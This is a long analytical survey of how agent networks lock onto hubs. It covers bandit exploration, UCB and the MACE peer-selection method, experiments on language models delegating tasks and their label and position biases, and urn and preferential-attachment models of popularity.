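An ordinary player paid 24 points per link and was worth 16 points to a direct partner, 12 points at a distance of two links and less beyond that. Some groups included a high-value player (worth twice as much at every distance), a low-cost player (who paid only 7 points per link) or one of each. Types were either public, so everyone knew who the special players were, or private, so participants knew only which types their group contained.

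| Special players | Types | Groups | Stars in rounds 1–5 | Stars in rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7 | 0% | 6% |
| Low-cost | Public | 6 | 10% | 17% |
| Low-cost | Private | 6 | 0% | 27% |
| High-value | Public | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| High-value | Private | 6 | 10% | 83% |
| One of each | Public | 4 | 0% | 95% |
| One of each | Private | 6 | 0% | 60% |

In the groups whose only special player was a high-value one, all 40 stars in the last five rounds had that player at the centre. Theory also allowed stable stars around an ordinary player, with the other players paying for the links, but none formed in the 300 rounds these ten groups played. Hiding the players' types did not change who became the hub.

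The value of a first link explains the high-value player's success better than the benefit to the group does. A link to the high-value player was worth 32 points and cost 24, so it was worthwhile even if nobody else joined, while a link to an ordinary player was worthwhile only if that player had other partners. The group benefit was small. An ordinary spoke would earn 56 points per round in a star around the high-value player, compared with 52 in a star around an ordinary player.

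When types were private, an ordinary player could expect a stranger to be worth only 19.2 points, less than the cost of a link. Short-sighted agents with the same beliefs would never have formed one. Yet every group in the experiment ended every round with at least one link. The participants' willingness to explore at an expected loss let them find the high-value player.

The high-value player's weakest result came in the private groups with one special player of each kind. Most of the final stars in these groups had the high-value player at the centre, but a few had the low-cost player, who was worth no more to others than an ordinary player. The same starting conditions could therefore lead to different hubs. The stars centred on the low-cost player are poor examples of lock-in, though, because the network with the highest total payoff was a star in which that player paid for all the links.

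The experiment involved few groups, but it is strong evidence against hubs forming by chance when people can easily change partners. Participants could rearrange all their links every round and see who was linked to whom, and they knew from the start that their group contained a better player.

### When the low-value hub survives

A low-value hub has to survive the period before it has enough partners. Suppose it is worth w to a direct partner and has m other spokes, each worth v. A spoke will stay if

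w + δmv ≥ c.

L needed only one other spoke to keep a partner, and even a hub with no value of its own would need only two. Once a hub has that many, its own quality hardly affects whether its partners stay, so they discover its weakness too late to remove it.

To reach that point, the hub must look worth trying at first, and its partners must be slow to leave, which may be because of a contract or noisy results. The hub must also be a broker, because a supplier that offers only its own work loses its place to a slightly better rival.

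To keep its position, a weak hub needs partners who cannot easily move together or pay one another to switch. It is safest when a better agent has no links, either because nobody would try it or because it lost its partners after an unlucky start. The other agents then have no evidence that a better hub exists. The laboratory participants, however, knew that there was a better hub and kept looking until they found it.

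## How one agent settles on the wrong partner

Unlike the laboratory participants, an agent that always returns to the partner with the best record may stop trying other partners after one unlucky result. This can happen even without a network, when a single agent has two possible partners.

### One try each

Statisticians call the problem a two-armed bandit. A player faces two slot machine levers with unknown payout rates and learns about a lever only by pulling it. Exploration means pulling a lever to learn more about it, while exploitation means pulling the one that has paid best so far. For an AI agent, the levers are partners and a payout is a task done correctly.

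Suppose peer A does 60 per cent of its tasks correctly and peer B does 50 per cent. An agent that doesn't know this tries each once, then always picks the peer with the higher success rate so far.

The probability that A fails its first task and B succeeds is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In that case, A's average is zero. B's average falls when B makes mistakes, but after n tasks it is still at least 1/n because B has succeeded at least once. The agent therefore never goes back to A, however often B fails.

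B can also win in other ways. The probability that both peers fail their first task is 0.2. If the agent breaks ties at random, the next peer to succeed then keeps the work for good, and in 45 per cent of these cases that peer is B. Even if both succeed at first, A may later have a run of failures that leaves its average too low for the agent to try it again. Altogether, the agent settles on B about 36 per cent of the time.

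Regret is the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best partner. B's success rate is 0.1 lower than A's, so an agent stuck with B for 1,000 tasks can expect about 100 extra failures. The risk of getting stuck doesn't shrink as the agent gains experience, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, prove a result of this kind for groups of any size. In their example, the best of N peers succeeds three times in four and all the others succeed once in four. A greedy agent tries each peer once. The best peer fails while at least one other succeeds with probability

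¼ × [1 − (¾)^(N − 1)].

The chance that the agent settles on the wrong partner is 6 per cent with two peers and 23 per cent with ten, because a larger group is more likely to include a weak peer that gets lucky. Once it has settled on that peer, the agent loses half a success per task on average. Its expected regret after T tasks is at least (T − 1)/32.

### A rule that goes back to check

An agent can avoid this trap by giving extra credit to partners it knows little about. The best-known way to do so is the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB), which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed in 2002. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, the agent picks the peer with the highest score

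μ̂ᵢ + c √(ln t / nᵢ).

Here μ̂ᵢ is peer i's success rate so far, nᵢ is the number of tasks it has had, and t is the current round. The constant c, which Choi and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the agent explores. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks each time a peer gets a task and slowly grows while the peer waits.

Suppose that by round 6, as in the case that trapped the greedy agent, A has failed its only task and B has succeeded in two out of four. A's score is √(ln 6) = 1.34, while B's is 0.5 + √(ln 6 / 4) = 1.17, so A gets another task. If B had succeeded every time, A would have waited only until round 11.

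*Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the agent checks a neglected option less and less often but never stops, because the logarithm grows ever more slowly without an upper limit. The agent therefore keeps sending some tasks to the worse peer. The number of these tasks grows only with the logarithm of the total number of tasks, so the average loss per task approaches zero.

### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

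Even an agent that explores as much as it should may settle on the worse partner. Michael Rothschild's *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) shows this for a shop that learns about its customers by charging different prices. The shop plans perfectly but values later profits less than immediate ones. After enough bad results with the better price, the expected gain from testing it again no longer covers the cost, and the shop may charge the worse price forever. Similarly, an agent with only ten tasks left would gain just one extra success on average by switching from B to A, which may not justify much testing.

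Jerker Denrell and James March described a related asymmetry, which they called the hot stove effect, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. A partner with a lucky start keeps getting work, so its record soon reflects its true quality, while one with an unlucky start gets no chance to correct its record, like an excluded agent in Zhang and van der Schaar's model.

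A mediocre partner can therefore become an agent's permanent choice if a better partner starts badly, even without a long run of luck of its own. Partners whose results vary a lot are also at a disadvantage, since they are more likely to start badly even if they are just as good on average.

### Language models with two peers

Choi and colleagues tested whether language models explore when they choose whom to delegate to. In each round, a model received a simple arithmetic question, such as 24 × 3, and had to pass it to one of two simulated peers, A or B. In the main test, A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5.

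The prompt listed how many questions each peer had received and answered correctly, along with its success rate. It also included a warning that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. Qwen2.5-7B (a small open model), GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds.

A program following UCB gave most questions to A in most runs and still sent some to B. The language models instead sent nearly every question to A in many runs and nearly every question to B in many others. They usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but often ended up sending nearly every question to one peer as well.

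Fifty rounds alone are too few to establish lock-in. Even if an agent asked each peer 25 questions, B would be level with A or ahead in about 28 per cent of runs. An agent would need to ask each peer around 200 questions to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A model that favours B after 50 rounds may therefore be interpreting its evidence correctly. But the two peaks do show that the models stopped collecting evidence long before they had enough.

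Choi and colleagues then widened the gap between the peers' success rates, to 0.6 and 0.4, and gave Qwen2.5-7B different kinds of help. They counted a run as locked in on the worse peer if B received most of the last ten questions.

| How the agent chose | Runs locked in on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with the ordinary prompt | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the UCB formula in its prompt | 23.3% |
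| Qwen2.5-7B with UCB scores from a calculator | 0.0% |
| UCB without a language model | 0.0% |

With the ordinary prompt, Qwen did no better than an agent that picks a partner by coin toss and keeps it. An agent that tried each peer once and then always chose the one with the better record would have settled on the worse peer in only about 28 per cent of runs. Giving Qwen the UCB formula helped, but Qwen could not apply it reliably. When a calculator supplied the formula's scores, Qwen followed them and lost almost exactly as much reward as UCB did alone.

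### Luck or a favourite label

The two peaks seem to be due to chance, since identical starting conditions led to different partners, but a model may also prefer peer A because of its name or because the prompt lists it first. Choi and colleagues varied A's success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 while keeping B's at 0.5. Even when A succeeded only one time in ten, Qwen often gave it nearly all the questions. This is hard to explain by luck, because a greedy agent that tried both peers once would have settled on A in only about one run in eight.

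A simple preference for A does not explain all the results either. In the test with success rates of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, that preference would have helped Qwen, yet half of its runs ended on B. Swapping the labels would have been the most direct way to separate the two explanations, but Choi and colleagues report no such test.

A simpler experiment shows how they can work together. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, asked GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek to search for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each planet yielded gold a quarter of the time. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds at each of four settings for randomness.

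The models almost always chose X first, a systematic bias caused by the label. At the least random setting, they then chose a single planet at least 80 per cent of the time in 90 to 97 per cent of games, but that planet was often Y. Overall, X received 61 per cent of Gemini-2.5's choices and about half of the other two models' choices. At the least random setting, a model gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same history, so most of the variation between games must have come from the luck of the payouts, with early results strongly influencing which planet a model stayed with.

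This passes the rerun test for luck, but neither planet was better, so no model could settle on the wrong one. When X gave a reward three quarters of the time and Y one quarter, the models chose X in 95 to 98 per cent of rounds at the least random setting. But X was also the planet they tended to choose first, so the experiment can't show how often they would have switched if their first choice had been the worse one.

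Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the AI models' choices. When the planets were equal, each new result moved an AI model's estimate only 9 to 22 per cent of the way towards that result, and the AI models chose the option with the highest estimate about as consistently as the fitted model allowed. An early lead is hard to reverse when estimates change slowly and the current favourite is nearly always chosen.

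Making the models' answers more random was a poor substitute for exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5 switched planets after about half of its losses in the unequal game. Its average total fell from 74 rewards to 50, partly because some of its answers were invalid. UCB explores options that have been tried few times, whereas random answers also send the agent back to options that have already given poor results.

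### Names and positions

Labels can have a much stronger effect when they mean something. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25 and changed only the options' names. They reported regret as a share of the maximum possible, from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst.

When the options had meaningless six-character names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret between 0.15 and 0.16, about the same as UCB. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task. OLMo-3.1, another open model, chose the worst option every time in a clothing-recommendation task, giving it a regret of 1.00. Most misleading names had little effect on Gemini, but its regret was 0.56 when the clothing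 descriptions were misleading.

The rewards in these tests had no random variation, so a single try revealed an option's value. Bad luck could not have misled the models, so the high regret reflects a bias that stopped them from trying the alternatives. The near-perfect scores with neutral names are encouraging, but they don't show that these models can cope with noisy rewards. Each condition also had only ten runs.

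An agent may choose a partner because of a name such as "Expert Solver", even when no record supports the choice. Austin and colleagues found that warning the models about misleading names and telling them to explore made them try more options. Negative rewards had a similar effect. Two of the three models were much more likely to try another option after a result below zero, even when it was the best result available. An agent might therefore keep a mediocre partner if the scoring system awards points, but drop the same partner if it deducts them.

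The effect of position varies between models. When *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested models on pairs of tools with neutral descriptions, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek picked the tool listed first in 80 to 97 per cent of trials. Claude picked it in only 21 per cent and tended to pick the second instead. But in a music-recommendation experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most language models showed little position bias, and less than people did, when each saw the songs in a random order.

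Whether information arrives all at once also matters. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), models had to open search results to find evidence. Nine of the ten models adopted a wrong answer more often when the page supporting it came first in the list, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, only one showed a clear effect. An agent that gets to know partners one at a time is more like the models that had to open the results themselves.

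In a card-gambling task in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), a model strongly favoured certain deck letters in its first round, and shuffling the decks reduced this bias without eliminating it. A fair test of early luck would shuffle names and positions in every run and check whether the model's final choice follows the name, the position or the early results.

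### The first offer

*Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, separates the effect of a partner's position in a list from the effect of when it responds. Bansal and colleagues had buying agents search among three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three list positions about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third in 57 per cent of restaurant searches and 67 per cent of building contractor searches.

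The order in which offers arrived affected the stronger models far more. Even GPT-4.1, which showed the weakest preference for first offers, accepted the third offer only 13 per cent of the time when hiring contractors. Bansal and colleagues suggest the agents took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several.

Longer lists of businesses did not lead to more exploration. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not get better deals. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the value customers got from their purchases fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

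A fast reply may be luck, but a business with faster servers would win every rerun. Either way, only the winning business then has a record, which would give a greedy agent with a memory a reason to return to it.

### GPT-5 and its favourite peer

Choi and colleagues also tested agents that could all choose one another. Four models (GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answered 99 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. After answering each question, every model went through three rounds of picking a peer, reading that peer's answer and revising its own. The prompt asked the models to balance exploration and exploitation, but GPT-5 picked Qwen in 294 of its 297 choices.

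Choi and colleagues interpret this as attachment to an arbitrary early favourite, but their accuracy figures make that less clear. Before any discussion, Qwen was the strongest peer GPT-5 could have picked, answering 35 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 28 per cent for Llama and 10 per cent for Mistral. By the final round, Mistral had risen to 47 per cent and Qwen had slipped to 33 per cent.

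Mistral probably improved by adopting answers from stronger models, including GPT-5. If so, GPT-5 would have learned little by consulting Mistral. The run is good evidence that GPT-5 hardly explored, and so had no way to notice that a different peer had become more accurate. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 chose the wrong partner, and we can't tell from a single run whether a different start would have led to a different favourite.

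### MACE, a rule for exploring peers

As a remedy, Choi and colleagues propose Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), which takes the choice of peer away from the language model. A separate program scores every peer before each round and picks the highest. The score extends UCB to situations in which a peer may be more useful for some questions than for others:

θ̂ᵀx + α √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x).

The list x describes a possible consultation in nine numbers, including how much the peer's current answer differs from the agent's own, how unusual that answer is in the group and how helpful the peer has been so far. The weights θ̂ turn these numbers into a predicted benefit. The matrix A records the kinds of situation in which the agent has already consulted this peer, and the square root uses it to give a larger bonus when the current situation is unfamiliar. The constant α scales this bonus.

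After each consultation, MACE updates the weights with a reward that averages the quality of the agent's new answer and how much the answer improved. Choi and colleagues prove that expected regret grows no faster than √T log T, so the average loss per task approaches zero. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the benefit is a weighted sum of these features.

The tests compared MACE with models prompted to explore, with random choice and with a fixed arrangement in which each agent consults its neighbour. They used GPQA, mathematics problems from Math500 and HotpotQA questions that require facts from two passages. In the HotpotQA test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held one passage, and only two passages were relevant. The table gives average accuracy after the last round of discussion, on questions MACE had not learned from.

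| How agents chose peers | HotpotQA | Math500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 26.9% | 68.3% | 57.6% |
| Prompt to explore | 24.3% | 60.3% | 46.0% |
| Random choice | 23.8% | 57.6% | 43.9% |
| Fixed neighbour | 24.7% | 54.2% | 45.2% |

During the learning phase on HotpotQA, the prompted models reached only 22.6 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for random choice. They often returned to the same peer even though the relevant passages moved to different agents with each question. This failure to explore hurt their results, but it was not lock-in on a weak partner, because no peer was better than the others in the long run. Describing the peers' records in words instead of numbers did not help.

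Good information about peers was of little use to an agent that always chose the peer it rated highest instead of exploring. When Choi and colleagues removed the uncertainty bonus from MACE during learning and changed nothing else, its accuracy on new HotpotQA questions fell from 26.9 to 19.3 per cent, below random choice. Plain UCB, which ignored the content of the answers, reached 22.7 per cent.

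MACE needs the correct answers while it learns, because its reward depends on them. Agents in a real market often can't tell whether a partner's work is right, or find out only much later.

The benefit also depends on how different the peers are, because settling on one too early does little harm when all the available partners are good. Choi and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. MACE and the prompted models had similar regret, although MACE still had higher final accuracy on new questions, at 76.5 per cent compared with 72.2 per cent.

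### Whether models use a partner's record

Early luck can mislead an agent through a partner's record only if the agent takes that record into account. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that some models barely do. They gave two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, the answers of two peers over five earlier rounds, in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The models then saw both peers' answers to a new question and had to give their own.

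After training the models on this task, Zhou and colleagues switched the peers' roles, so that the reliable peer was wrong and the unreliable one was right. When the peers explained their reasoning, accuracy changed by only −5.4 to +2.7 percentage points, though a model that trusted the peers' records should have done much worse. The models were judging the current answers and largely ignoring who gave them. They also had little independence, as their accuracy fell below 50 per cent in every test when both peers were wrong.

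The remedy that gives the paper its title splits the decision into two steps. The model first gets only the history and writes a short profile of each peer's reliability. It then gets the new question, the peers' answers and this profile, but not the history. Even without extra training, this raised Qwen's accuracy on programming questions from 50.0 to 75.7 per cent when the peers gave only their answers. Zhou and colleagues also trained models with a reward for naming the reliable peer. With the full method, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed a 30-billion-parameter model that had no access to the history, and leading models came close to 100 per cent.

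Those peers were always right or always wrong, so five rounds were enough to tell them apart. If their success rates were 0.6 and 0.5, the worse peer would have the better record after five tasks each in 26 per cent of cases. A model taught to rely on records would then be relying partly on luck. In this setting the damage would be temporary, because the agent sees every peer's answer in every round and keeps gathering evidence about all of them. An agent that has to choose one partner at a time gathers evidence only about the partner it chooses, so its mistake could last.

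Newer models do respond to a partner's history, but they differ greatly in how willing they are to learn about one. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The models knew the costs and probabilities, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, while Qwen3.8 27B did so in 56.5 per cent.

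In 15 of the scenarios, the best opening move had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed something useful about a partner. In one, an agent could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on a single adviser, at 1.860. Reserving both routes would reveal only whether at least one worked, while relying on one adviser would reveal whether that adviser was right. Knowing this would improve the agent's later decisions and reduce the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681.

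| Model | Chose to learn (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was willing to pay for information. In seven matched scenarios where it could buy an explicit audit of a partner, it bought the audit every time. It also paid for tests in 29 of 32 scenarios where testing was not worth the cost. But it did not treat giving a partner ordinary work as another way to learn about that partner. An agent with this habit might audit its current partner thoroughly and still never discover that another would do the job better.

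Sol's perfect score is evidence against Choi and colleagues' view that language models are fundamentally unable to explore. However, Chu and Huang's scenarios last only three decisions and state the odds in advance, which makes planning easier than in a long series of noisy dealings with strangers. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports that when results are noisy, models still divide their measurements badly between testing new options and rechecking earlier ones. The five models it tested included GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, but all five ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

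## How separate choices add up to one hub

If a hundred agents each settle on a favourite partner through their own luck, they will not all settle on the same one. In the ten-peer example of Choi and colleagues, the best peer succeeds three times in four and the others once in four, and about a quarter of greedy agents end up with a weak partner. Those agents are spread across nine weak peers, so each weak peer gets about three of the hundred, too few to bring it near the centre, while the best peer gets about 75.

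Skyrms and Pemantle's *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* describes the same pattern in a group whose members visit one another. Each agent gives every other agent a weight, starting at 1, and chooses whom to visit in proportion to these weights. All visits go equally well, and each adds 1 to the visitor's weight for the agent visited. In a simulation of 1,000 rounds, the agents' habits settled after a few hundred rounds into an uneven pattern that differed from run to run. One agent made more than half its visits to a single partner. But each agent's habits were statistically independent of everyone else's, so the group had no tendency to converge on a shared favourite.

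A weak agent can become central only if something aligns the other agents' choices. They may prefer partners that many others already use, or they may all read the same ratings.

### One urn or a hundred

The simplest model of popularity is the Pólya urn. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the colours stand for two agents and each draw stands for a customer hiring one of them, customers choose an agent in proportion to the jobs it has already had.

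The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance that both are black is the same, which leaves one third for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible number of red balls is equally likely. Robin Pemantle explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share of red balls always approaches a fixed value, but that value is random and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Economists have called this lock-in, but if the two agents are equally good, the result is only path-dependent.

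Work is much more likely to be split unevenly between suppliers when customers share an urn. Suppose a hundred customers each have their own urn for the same two suppliers. In about 96 per cent of reruns, each supplier's long-run share of all the work would lie between 44 and 56 per cent. If a registry shows all the customers the same count of past jobs, they in effect draw from one urn, and the shares would lie in that range in only 12 per cent of reruns.

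Even a shared urn rarely produces a single hub. With ten agents starting with one ball each, the largest final share averages 29 per cent, and the chance that any agent ends up with more than half the work is about 2 per cent. But quality doesn't affect the process, so the weakest agent is as likely as any other to get the largest share.

### When an early leader stays ahead

Preferential attachment applies the same idea to a growing network. New agents arrive one at a time, and each links to an existing agent with a probability proportional to f(k), where k is the number of links that agent already has. The function f determines how much an agent's existing links help it gain new ones. An agent with ten links is ten times as likely to get the next link as an agent with one if f(k) = k, but only about three times as likely if f(k) = √k.

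Dereich and Mörters (2008), in *Random networks with sublinear preferential attachment*, proved that one agent eventually takes the lead for good if the sum

Σ 1/f(k)²

is finite. They call this agent a persistent hub. If the sum is infinite, the lead keeps changing hands for ever. For powers of k, the dividing line is the square root: √k is just too weak to produce a persistent hub, and any higher power up to k itself is strong enough.

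The terms in the sum are squared because they are variances of waiting times. If each agent independently gains links at a rate of f(k) per day when it has k links, its wait for the next link averages 1/f(k) days and has a variance of 1/f(k)². The sum adds up these variances, so it measures the total luck in how quickly an agent gains links. When f(k) = k, the sum is about 1.64, and the first ten links account for 94 per cent of it. Later waits add so little variance that a clear lead is then very hard to reverse. When f(k) = √k, each tenfold increase in links adds another 2.3 to the sum, which grows without limit, so any lead can still be reversed.

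Dereich and Mörters needed f to be concave, meaning that each extra link adds no more attraction than the one before. Banerjee and Bhamidi (2020), in *Persistence of hubs in growing random networks*, replaced this with the weaker condition that f never decreases and grows at most in proportion to k. They also found that the ranking below the leader eventually stops changing, for example among the ten agents with the most links.

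Some condition of this kind is necessary. *A counter-example to persistence in generalised preferential attachment trees* (Iyer, 2026) constructs a rule for which the sum is finite but no leader lasts. Under this rule, an agent's attraction is very large at most link counts but drops sharply at a few, so every leader eventually stalls and others overtake it. A real market is unlikely to work like this. Iyer also notes that for a fixed group of competitors, as in an urn, the sum alone determines whether a lead becomes permanent.

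| Strength of popularity | Long-run result in a growing network |
|---|---|
| f(k) = √k | The lead changes hands for ever |
| f(k) = k | One agent keeps the lead, but others go on gaining links |
| f(k) = k² | One agent receives almost every new link |

An agent can keep a permanent lead without the network becoming a star. When f(k) = k, an agent's links grow only with the square root of the network's size, so by the time 10,000 agents have joined, the first has about 1 per cent of all links. It may stay ahead of every rival, but most agents have no direct link to it.

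A star forms only if customers favour popular agents more than in proportion to their popularity. Suppose two equally good agents each start with a count of 1, each job adds 1 to the count, and customers choose in proportion to the square of the counts. The agent that gets the first job is then four times as likely as its rival to get the second and, if it does, nine times as likely to get the third. The chance that it gets every job after the first is 54 per cent. If customers chose in proportion to the counts, that chance would be zero. A registry that lists agents by past jobs may come closer to the squared rule, because customers who look only at the top of the list give the leader far more than its proportional share.

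Part of a hub's advantage comes from age. Dereich and Mörters show that when hubs persist, the older of two agents remains more likely to be ahead, however large the network grows. The order of arrival may be random, but if the same agent always enters a market first, its advantage is a systematic bias that recurs in every rerun. A rerun test should therefore shuffle the order of arrival as well as the early results.

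### Habits that form between two partners

Popularity leads a whole group to choose the same partner, whereas mutual experience tends to divide the group into pairs. In another version of Skyrms and Pemantle's model, each visit makes both the visitor and the host more likely to visit the other in future.

With three agents, these habits always even out eventually, so that each agent divides its visits equally between the other two. But after 1,000 rounds, two of the agents often still largely ignore the third, and traces of the early imbalance can last beyond a million rounds. A market may therefore close before the imbalance disappears.

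Skyrms and Pemantle then let the agents gradually forget by multiplying all old weights by 0.9 after each round. In simulations with ten agents, the group usually broke into pairs whose members visited only each other, and chance in the early rounds determined who paired with whom. Stars could also form, with one agent in the middle dividing its visits among several others.

These stars did not survive small mistakes. If agents occasionally visit someone at random, two outer agents in a star will eventually meet, and they can then form a lasting pair that no longer needs the centre. Skyrms and Pemantle prove that when such mistakes are rare, the agents spend nearly all their time in pairs, with one group of three if the number of agents is odd. Agents in this model gain nothing from a partner's other links, so the centre has no indirect benefits to offer, unlike the weak hub in Song and van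 der Schaar's model.

A partner's quality starts to matter when agents earn more from some visits than from others. In the stag hunt, a game that Skyrms and Pemantle take from Rousseau, two partners who both hunt stag earn 1 each. A stag hunter whose partner hunts rabbit earns nothing, while a rabbit hunter earns 0.75 with any partner. Without forgetting, stag hunters end up visiting only stag hunters, because their visits to rabbit hunters add no weight. But an agent that chooses by habit doesn't compare a partner with the best alternative, so a partner that gives a small reward still gains weight at each visit and can keep its visitors for a long time.

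### How slowly success corrects an early lead

If customers choose in proportion to past successes instead of past jobs, the urn gains a ball only when a job goes well. Alan Beggs studied this form of learning in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Medical statisticians use the same urn to assign more patients to the treatment that seems to work.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs*, credit Beggs, along with Bélisle and Melfi, with proving that the best option's share approaches 100 per cent. Caterina May and Nancy Flournoy worked out the speed in 2007. After n tasks, the number given to the worse of two options grows as n raised to the power p₂/p₁, where p₂ is the worse option's success rate and p₁ is the better one's. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the exponent is 5/6, so the worse partner's share falls only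 as

n^(−1/6).

Halving that share takes 64 times as many tasks.

Early luck therefore never causes permanent lock-in, but its effects can take a long time to fade. If the urn starts with one ball for each partner, Zhang and colleagues' formulas imply that the worse partner receives more than half of the first thousand tasks in about 29 per cent of runs, and more than half of the first million in about 10 per cent. An agent that always chooses the partner with the better record settles permanently on the worse partner in about 36 per cent of runs. After a thousand tasks, an observer would find it hard to tell the two rules apart.

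Quality can also make popularity grow faster. In a model that Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, propose, each agent has a fixed fitness η, and newcomers link to it in proportion to ηk, its fitness times its number of links. An agent that joined when the network had t₀ members has, by the time there are t members, a number of links proportional to

(t/t₀)^(η/C),

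where the constant C depends on how fitness varies across the network. Fitter agents have a larger exponent, so a good latecomer eventually overtakes a mediocre agent that was there from the start.

A fitter latecomer can again take a very long time to overtake an early hub. If the first agent has a fitness of 0.6 and the hundredth has 0.9, the formula predicts that the hundredth will pull ahead once the network has about a million members. If the first agent's fitness is 0.8, the network must reach 10¹⁸ members. A much fitter latecomer therefore overtakes the early hub within a plausible time, but a hub that is only slightly less fit may keep its lead for as long as the network exists.

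In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási distinguish three kinds of network: those in which the first to arrive have the advantage, those in which the fittest grow fastest, and those in which one winner takes a large part of all links. Researchers have found such winners in scientific citation networks, according to *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018). When a star forms around the fittest agent in every rerun, the concentration is not due to luck.

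The fitness model understates how hard correction is for agents that have to learn about one another. In the model, newcomers respond to an agent's true quality from the day it arrives. If they can judge an agent only by its record, a better latecomer has no advantage until another agent tries it.

### One bad rating that everyone reads

Shared ratings can prevent that trial. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who arrive one at a time, read all past ratings of two options, choose one and rate it. Each customer wants the best result for themselves and doesn't explore to help later customers.

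In the five-agent example, agents A and B handle 60 and 90 per cent of tasks correctly. If the ratings start with one trial of each, there is a 6 per cent chance that A succeeds and B fails. Every customer then picks A, like the greedy agent with two peers, so nobody gives B the second rating that would begin to correct its first.

If a hundred agents each ran their own trials, about six of them would make this mistake. With shared ratings, the expected number is still six, but only because there is a 6 per cent chance that all hundred make the mistake together. If they do, the network becomes a star with A as its weak hub, which scattered errors would not produce.

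Shared ratings do harm when they arrive early enough to stop the trials that would have corrected them. If all hundred agents tried both A and B before reading anyone else's rating, their combined record would put A ahead only about once in ten million cases.

Starting with more ratings reduces the risk of permanent failure only slowly when the two options have similar success rates. Extra ratings quickly make it unlikely that all of the better option's early ratings are bad, but it can lose its customers with an average only slightly below its rival's. Let N be the number of initial ratings of each option and Δ the difference between their success rates. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, while N is small compared with 1/Δ², the risk shrinks no faster than 1/√N. For success rates of 60 and 50 per cent, 1/Δ² is 100, so up to roughly 100 initial ratings of each option, quadrupling the number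 may only halve the risk. For 90 and 60 per cent, 1/Δ² is about 11, so a modest number of early ratings reduces the risk much more.

Customers may be optimistic about options with few ratings, which encourages them to explore. A fixed amount of optimism reduces the risk of failure but never removes it. Optimism must grow with the logarithm of the number of customers to remove the risk, as it does in the UCB rule. Pessimism about these options leaves the risk about the same as with no bias.

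Only some customers need to be optimistic. If one in ten is, Banihashem and colleagues find that the group's lasting losses are about as small as if everyone were. The losses from initial exploration are up to ten times as high, because the group has to wait for its optimists to arrive. A few agents that keep trying neglected partners can therefore protect all the others, as long as everyone can read their results.

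Agents with several tasks have a reason of their own to explore, since what they learn from one task may help with the next. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) tests whether this is enough to keep a group from abandoning the better option. In its model, each agent makes a fixed number of choices in a row, plans them perfectly and then leaves its results for the next agent. Each attempt carries a small penalty. The group can still abandon the better option for good, however many choices each agent makes. This doesn't require unusual starting beliefs or success rates, and the expected loss grows in proportion to time.

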